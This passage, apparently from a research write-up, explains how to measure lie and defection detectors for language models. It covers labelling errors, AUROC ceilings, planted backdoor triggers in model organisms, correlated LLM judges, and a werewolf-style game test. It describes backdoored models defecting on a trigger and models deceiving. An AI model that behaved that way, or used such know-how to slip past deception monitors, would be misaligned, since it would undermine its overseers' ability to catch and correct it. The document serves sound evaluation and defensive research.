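These calculations assume that the labeller's mistakes are random, but they usually follow a pattern, which a detector can learn. Suppose the labeller's 999 false positives are exactly the stories with a lying narrator. A detector that flags only those stories would have an AUROC of 0.96 against the labels but just under 0.5 against the truth, because it would catch no defections.

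In the extreme case, a detector that copied the labeller would score 1.0, while a perfect detector would score 0.54. Smith and colleagues are therefore wary of replacing MASK's labels with the verdicts of a language model that reads the whole transcript. They often agreed with the model's verdicts more than with MASK's labels. But if those verdicts became the labels, the model would by definition score 100% as a detector, and nobody could fairly compare a probe with it.

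A very high score can be a sign that a detector has learned the labeller's mistakes. If mistakes are random, the highest possible AUROC is 1 − (a+b)/2, where a and b are the shares of wrong labels among the examples labelled deceptive and honest. In the study by Hopkins and colleagues, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on roughly 53 of 65 cases. If the other 18% were random labelling mistakes, and the balanced test data had the same share, no detector could have exceeded about 0.82. Their fine-tuned detectors reached 0.95 on familiar types of lie. Either GPT-5 was right in some cases where the human was wrong, the small sample was misleading, or the detectors had partly learned to predict GPT-5's mistakes.

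### Getting better labels

The most reliable positives are planted ones. A tester runs a model organism with its known trigger, confirms that it defected, and adds the response to the test. Confirmation is necessary because triggers don't always work. The Llama model defected on only 48% of its triggered prompts. If a tester had labelled all of them as positive, 52% of those labels would have been wrong, and a perfect detector of defections would have scored 0.74.

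If the positives are planted, a tester can use natural traffic as the negatives without labelling it, as Jain and colleagues do. At a base rate of 0.1%, only one in 1,000 of these negatives is deceptive, so a perfect detector would still have an AUROC of 0.9995. The mislabelled negatives have a larger effect on measurements of low false-positive rates. The same detector would flag the 100 real defections hidden in the traffic, and the tester would record a false-positive rate of 0.1% when the true rate was zero.

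Somebody therefore has to review the flagged cases, preferably more than once and without seeing the detector's scores. In the running example, adding a second labeller who has the same error rates but makes independent mistakes would cut *a* from 91% to 10% and raise a perfect detector's observed score from 0.54 to 0.95.

Language models acting as judges are unlikely to make independent mistakes. On the cases that Hopkins and colleagues labelled "games", each of their five judges agreed with the majority verdict at least 95% of the time, but the majority agreed with the human annotator on only six cases out of ten. A sixth similar judge would probably have made the same mistakes. A human reviewer or a mechanical check, such as running an attack on the generated code, is more likely to catch those mistakes.

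The tester needs to review a random sample of unflagged responses as well as the flagged ones, to find deception the labeller missed. Even if a sample of 1,000 contains no deception, the rate among all unflagged responses could still be 0.3%, or about 300 defections in 98,906 responses. The labeller would then have found only about a quarter of all defections. Sampling suspicious-looking responses more heavily finds more of the misses for the same effort, but to estimate the overall rate, the tester then needs to weight each case by how unlikely it was to be chosen.

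Smith and colleagues also suggest a test that needs no labels. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes helps a player win, and one of them gets the lie detector. Without the detector, each should win half the time, so chance is 50%, and a higher win rate for the model that has it shows that the detector is useful. The game has to prevent shortcuts. In werewolf, for example, a detector could do well just by working out who is a werewolf, since those players have the most reason to lie.

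Planted defections can also help explain a surprising score. If a detector is near chance on labels from natural traffic but does well on planted defections, the labels are the first thing to suspect. If it does well against a judge's labels but fails on planted defections, it may have learned patterns in how the judge labels, or the trigger may be unfamiliar to it. Even if it does well on both, the planted defections are trained behaviour, which may be a reflex.
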